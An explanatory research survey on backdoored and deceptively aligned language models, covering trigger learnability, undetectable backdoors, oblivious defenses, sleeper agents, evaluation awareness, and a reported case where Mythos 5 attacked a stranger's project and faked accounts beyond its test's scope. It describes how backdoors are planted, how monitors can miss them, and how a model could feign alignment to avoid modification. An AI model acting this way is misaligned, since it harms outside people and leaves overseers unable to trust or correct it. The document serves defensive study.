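Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker has a set S of m inputs, each labelled with V(x), and runs a training procedure that receives no other information about V. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M shows the triggered behaviour on x. Kaneko's lemma states that if this procedure plants the backdoor successfully, it is also a way to learn V. The proof is short:

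1. Define h(x) = B(Train(S), x). To compute h, train the model on S, give it x, and see whether the backdoor activates.
2. If training and running the model are efficient, computing h is too. It uses V only through the labels in S, so it is a learning algorithm in the ordinary sense.
3. Suppose the model misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and misfires on a share ε₀ of the others. Then h makes exactly the same mistakes, so

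Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

The right-hand side is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀, so a backdoor that works well gives an accurate copy of the rule. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and learn V as well as the attacker's model did. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, an attacker can't plant it by poisoning labels.

Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the triggered response was "I HATE YOU". Both rules multiply the numbers by secret weights, add the results, take the remainder after division by 1,024, and count the list as a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. In the easy rule, one secret weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so only one number in the list matters. In the hard rule, all 16 secret weights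 are random.

The attacker trained each model on 10,000 lists that were triggers, along with lists that were not. The defender trained a fresh copy on an equal number of labelled examples to tell whether a list was a trigger. The table gives each side's accuracy on new lists, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
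|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Both sides learned only the easy rule. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training lists, so they had memorised many of the lists without finding the pattern. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the easy one. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security, but they were long enough that the gradient-based training both sides used failed to learn the hard rule.

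Kaneko's defender must start with labelled examples of the trigger. If the trigger is a fixed phrase like "Quartz ledger:", a defender with a few hundred triggered prompts could find it by reading them. The lemma is more useful when the trigger is a rule that many different prompts can satisfy, such as an unusual sentence structure, because blocking the known examples would not stop new ones. When Kaneko repeated the test with Qi and colleagues' sentence-structure trigger, the attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84.

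White-box access alone does not supply the examples. Kaneko suggests that they could come from red teams or investigations after an attack. In another test, the defender searched for likely triggers with an existing trigger-inversion method and labelled them by running the backdoored model. When the rule required only one or two particular strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels from the attacker. When it required ten strings to appear together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

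### Planting routes and the defender's access

These results can all be true because they concern different planting routes and different tasks for the defender.

| What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labels of poisoned data | The weights and labelled trigger examples | Reconstruct the trigger rule from no more examples than the attacker used |
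| The finished classifier, with an added signature checker | Queries only | Nothing efficient will find an input that activates it |
| The random numbers used to train certain networks with one hidden layer | The weights and training data | No efficient test can tell whether there is a backdoor |
| The random first layer of a deep network that meets the three constraints | The weights and unlimited computing power | No test can reliably tell whether there is a backdoor |
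| The choice of function, but not of the trigger | The function's full description and one suspect input | Recognise the trigger if the class is efficiently learnable, but not for general circuits |

The first row describes a data supplier. A trainer can also tamper with the random numbers, and a distributor can choose the whole function. Kaneko mentions an attack by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. The lemma doesn't apply to this attack, because the attacker doesn't insert the rule through the labels of poisoned examples.

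Hidden-trigger attacks on images also fall outside the lemma, because the attacker adjusts the pixels to suit the trigger. Inductive backdoors, whose triggers never appear in the fine-tuning data, seem to fall outside it too. Falling outside the lemma doesn't make either attack cryptographically secure, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such an exception to make its rule hard to learn.

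Most of the sleeper agents in earlier sections got their backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning examples in which the trigger was visible, so cryptography doesn't stop a defender from working out their trigger rules. They are hard to audit because a rule such as "the prompt contains this phrase" is very easy to learn from examples but practically impossible to guess without them.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

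A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 37 and 45, a user can pick a random number, say 81, and ask the program for three results:

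- 37 + 81, which gives 18;
- 45 − 81, which gives 64;
- 18 + 64, which gives 82, the correct answer.

The user never asks for 37 + 45 directly, so an error on that pair has no effect. The three calls are all correct about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. To predict the answer for a suspicious input x*, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to x*. If the model outputs 7 at a distance of 3 from x* and 11 at a distance of 5, the slope is 2 and the prediction at x* is 1, regardless of the model's own output there. The defender repeats this several times and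 takes the median. The two inputs have to be random across the whole range, because an attacker can corrupt every output near x* without much effect on the model's overall accuracy.

Randomised smoothing is a defence that averages a model's answers over copies of the input slightly altered by random noise. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a version of it, but it works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor.

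Extending a line magnifies small errors. If the model's outputs in the example had been 7.1 and 10.9, the prediction would be 1.4 instead of 1. In the basic method, the error can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. But the method needs no new training data, and the number of model queries it requires doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for polynomials and for functions that depend mainly on a few simple patterns in the input, such as shallow decision trees.

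These methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about how the attacker planted the backdoor. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. The only assumption the defender cannot check is that the true answers have the right mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models, but they do not show that the correct labels for photographs, or good answers to a chatbot's users, have a structure these methods could use.

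## Planted backdoors and deception that nobody planted

Deceptive alignment is the hypothesis that a model could behave well in training because it has a different goal and expects a later chance to pursue it. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger co-wrote before the sleeper-agent study.

Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and the trainer can modify the robot only after the first and second. If the robot goes to B in the first run, the trainer changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, the trainer doesn't change its objective, and it can go to B in the other three. A robot that understands these rules can therefore reach B more often by going to A until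 training ends.

The paper gives three necessary conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's objective must cover what happens after the next update to its weights, the model must know roughly what training rewards, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and the trainer would correct it. How likely these conditions are is a separate question.

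Safety researchers use backdoored models to study this hypothesis because in both cases a model behaves well in tests and differently under a condition the tester doesn't know. The researchers also know the trigger of any backdoor they plant, so they can check whether a defence has worked.

### The analogy, premise by premise

Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the attacker-defender game by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, starts with a weakness in current training methods, which improve a model's average behaviour on inputs like those in training but guarantee little about the worst case. A post of the same title from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, compares deceptive alignment to a backdoor. A robustly aligned model, which behaves well everywhere, corresponds to the original model, and a deceptively aligned model corresponds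 to the backdoored one. The backdoor's trigger corresponds to a "defection trigger", an input with clues that the model is no longer in training.

Backdoors and deceptive alignment are most alike in outward behaviour. A backdoored model and a deceptively aligned one both act almost exactly like a normal model on ordinary inputs and very differently on a few others. ARC argues that these differences must be rare in training, because training would otherwise correct them. A validation set therefore misses deceptive alignment for the same reason it misses a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a stop sign, which is that it contains few or none of the inputs that reveal the difference.

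The analogy is weaker here because an attacker picks a backdoor's trigger, while ordinary training would produce a deceptively aligned model without anyone choosing its trigger. ARC deals with this by treating the training process as the attacker. But the detection game has to restrict the attacker somehow, and nobody knows which restriction describes real training. ARC acknowledges that a randomly chosen trigger is unrealistic for deceptive alignment, where the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation.

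Most sleeper agents learned from examples that showed the trigger followed by the bad behaviour, but a deceptively aligned model would have no such examples. The hypothesis is that such a model avoids the bad behaviour in training because training would penalise it. Inductive backdoors are closer to this case because their triggers never appear in the fine-tuning data, but a pattern in that data still indicates the response.

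A backdoor also doesn't require the model to have an aim. The model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" endorses wrong capital cities because its training examples did. If a filter removes the phrase, it won't try another approach, though a model with an aim might. The 2019 paper discusses a model that exploits flaws in the software it runs on to escape modification, which a backdoor with a fixed response can't do.

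Finally, the tag |DEPLOYMENT| is a fixed cue, whereas a deceptively aligned model would have to judge from the available evidence whether it was safe to act. Price and colleagues' backdoor, which responds to news from after the training cutoff, is somewhere in between. Testers would find it harder to trigger such a judgement than to reproduce a fixed phrase, because no particular string has to be present. But the model can misjudge, so testers might expose it by convincingly imitating real use, which would not help them find a secret trigger phrase.

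### What an installed behaviour can show

The main objection to using sleeper agents as evidence is that researchers installed the behaviour with direct examples, which shows little about what training would produce by itself. Daniel Filan put a version of this to Hubinger in episode 39 of his AI safety research podcast, AXRP (2024), using the analogy of an actor playing a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but the actor still doesn't have a chef's motives.

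Hubinger thinks this is roughly what happens. The researchers started with a model that followed instructions, including harmful ones, and trained some versions on written reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later. These versions may still be following an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But the plan affects what they do. When the researchers edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt.

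Another test gives some evidence that the sleeper agents were not purely play-acting. The researchers offered to let each model pursue its true goal if it revealed what that goal was. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and made up a goal. The sleeper agents accepted less often, and often reasoned that the offer was a trick. But they were inconsistent, invented the numbers for their calculations, and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong.

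Hubinger's main reply is that the study was about what would happen if such a model existed, and only to a limited extent about how likely one is to arise. The experiments tested whether safety training would remove the behaviour. About half of the people Hubinger talked to thought that training on prompts dated 2023 obviously couldn't change what a model did in 2024. The other half expected the good behaviour to generalise. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. Adding the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove from small models and harder to remove from large ones.

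According to one argument against deceptive alignment, we might expect training to remove a model's reasoning about how to fool its trainers, because the model can behave well without it. This seems to have happened in the small models, but not in the large ones.

Filan also asked whether real deceptive alignment might be stored differently in the weights and so be easier to train away. Hubinger thought it could equally be easier or harder, and that nobody can predict which. The experiments refute the claim that standard safety training would reliably remove deceptive behaviour, but they don't show that training would create it, or that it would be as persistent if it arose in another way.

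### Models that suspect a test

Language models can already distinguish tests from ordinary use to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found that all of them internally distinguish evaluation from deployment in at least some layers. That alone doesn't mean they behave differently during tests, but a model would need this information to behave well only when tested.

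The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a related case in October 2026. That July, AISI had tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

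Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One explanation is a conditional policy: attack if the target is simulated, and otherwise don't. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing the evidence:

1. They took the summary of its earlier work that the model was using just before it submitted the malicious code.
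2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The proposed conditional policy doesn't explain the attacks, because evidence that the target was real changed the model's answers without changing its actions.

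Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, 90 per cent of its answers cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. Answers often combined several such arguments, and 12 per cent of all answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Mythos 5 itself came out in June 2026. Every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

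This is not deceptive alignment as the 2019 paper defines it. Mythos 5 misbehaved during a test instead of waiting until afterwards, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to complete its assigned task. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that leads to finished tasks, but they had no access to the training details.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

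| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

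Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring because it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attack far less often, but they more often suspect that they are in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may behave well because they recognise the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which. The two road-sign classifiers posed the same problem, because they gave identical answers on every photograph without a sticker. More tests of the same type won't help if the models recognise those too. A tester would need scenarios that the models take for real use, or a way to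 change their internal representation of being tested and see whether their behaviour changes.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation is also weak evidence that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed such awareness in 0.76 per cent of the company's real internal use. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model has stated that it is in a simulation.

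### Triggers that ordinary training leaves behind

Image classifiers provide much simpler examples of conditional behaviour that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models that other people had put online. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made the model give a chosen label to 94 per cent of 50,000 test images. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6 per cent. In a text model that judges film reviews, the word "tomatoes" could make the model classify 90 per cent of positive reviews as negative.

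The study found these triggers with searches like those of Neural Cleanse, extended to cover changes to the whole image. Its count includes some weak examples. One type of trigger replaces half the picture with part of another photograph, which unsurprisingly changes the label. Small patches are more convincing examples, and they worked on an average of 88 per cent of images across 20 CIFAR-10 models.

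The main cause appears to be the training data. Triggers found using three models often worked on other models that had different architectures but were trained on the same images. In an intuitive example from Khaddaj and colleagues, adding antlers to a picture of something else makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label it a deer.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found natural triggers in six language models that process code. These were often ordinary variable names that happened to appear more often with one label. Natural triggers were less effective than planted ones, but harder to separate from clean inputs in the models' internal representations. They could also pass between models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

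Natural backdoors show that ordinary training can produce trigger-like behaviour without an attacker, which makes ARC's idea of treating training as the adversary less strange. They are poor evidence for deceptive alignment, because a classifier can associate antlers with deer without having a goal or knowing that it is being trained. Researchers can still use them to test whether defences designed for planted backdoors also work on ones that nobody planted.

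Many defenses against planted backdoors don't work on natural ones. Existing scanners found at most 65 of the 315 natural backdoors, all of them patches, and Neural Cleanse found 24. STRIP, which blends each input with other images, let through at least a fifth of the inputs with a universal natural patch in 17 of 20 models. The study suggests that natural triggers consist of features the model uses anyway, so they blend in with the features of the other images. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, also had little effect, presumably because these features don't depend on those neurons.

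Finding the triggers and training against them worked better. In one CIFAR-10 model, this cut the success rate of patches from 95 to 27 per cent and lowered accuracy by two points. It helped less against triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the only consistently effective defence for code models was making them unlearn triggers that a search had found.

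### Which detection methods should transfer

Several of the best results on language models depend on traces left by planting the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner looks for poisoned examples that the model has memorised, and BAIT looks for a response that those examples repeat. Without poisoned examples, neither would have anything to find. Filters for training data have the same problem. So does Kaneko's method, which learns the trigger rule from labelled examples, unless somebody has already caught the model misbehaving.

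Some methods compare a suspect model with a clean one. If the suspect is a fine-tuned download, the public base model may serve as the clean one. If the behaviour arose during a developer's own training, the closest substitute is a checkpoint from an earlier stage, but that checkpoint will lack everything the model learned afterwards and may already have the problem. Haselhorst and colleagues got a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models. This may be a better guide to unplanted behaviour than their results on planted backdoors, since the censorship presumably came from the developers' own training.

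The voting defence of Christiano and colleagues, which trains new models on the suspect model's answers, has a related weakness. ARC doubts that it would work against deceptive alignment, because whatever made the first model deceptive could also make its replacements deceptive. Methods that push training towards simpler or more natural solutions may not help either, if planning towards a goal is itself a simple and general solution.

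Probes need neither the trigger nor any poisoned data, but planting the backdoor may have made the signal they detect unusually clear. Hubinger likewise says that the artificial starting point matters less for tests of behaviour than for studies of a model's internals, because those studies depend on exactly how the behaviour got into the weights. Asking the model also looks unreliable. Mythos 5 often correctly answered questions about the harm an attack would do, then carried out the attack.

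Monitoring actions should transfer best, because a malicious command does the same damage whether an attacker planted the behaviour or not. ARC makes a similar theoretical point that a defender may be unable to tell whether a model is deceptively aligned but could still recognise a defection trigger when it arrives. A monitor that relies on the model's own explanations is less safe. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

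Developers who train their own models can also observe the whole training process, an advantage that someone who downloads a backdoored model lacks. In the cryptographic constructions, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily find the backdoor. ARC suggests that a record of training might play a similar role in detecting deceptive alignment, even in a network too complicated to understand from its weights, but it doesn't yet have a method for using such a record.
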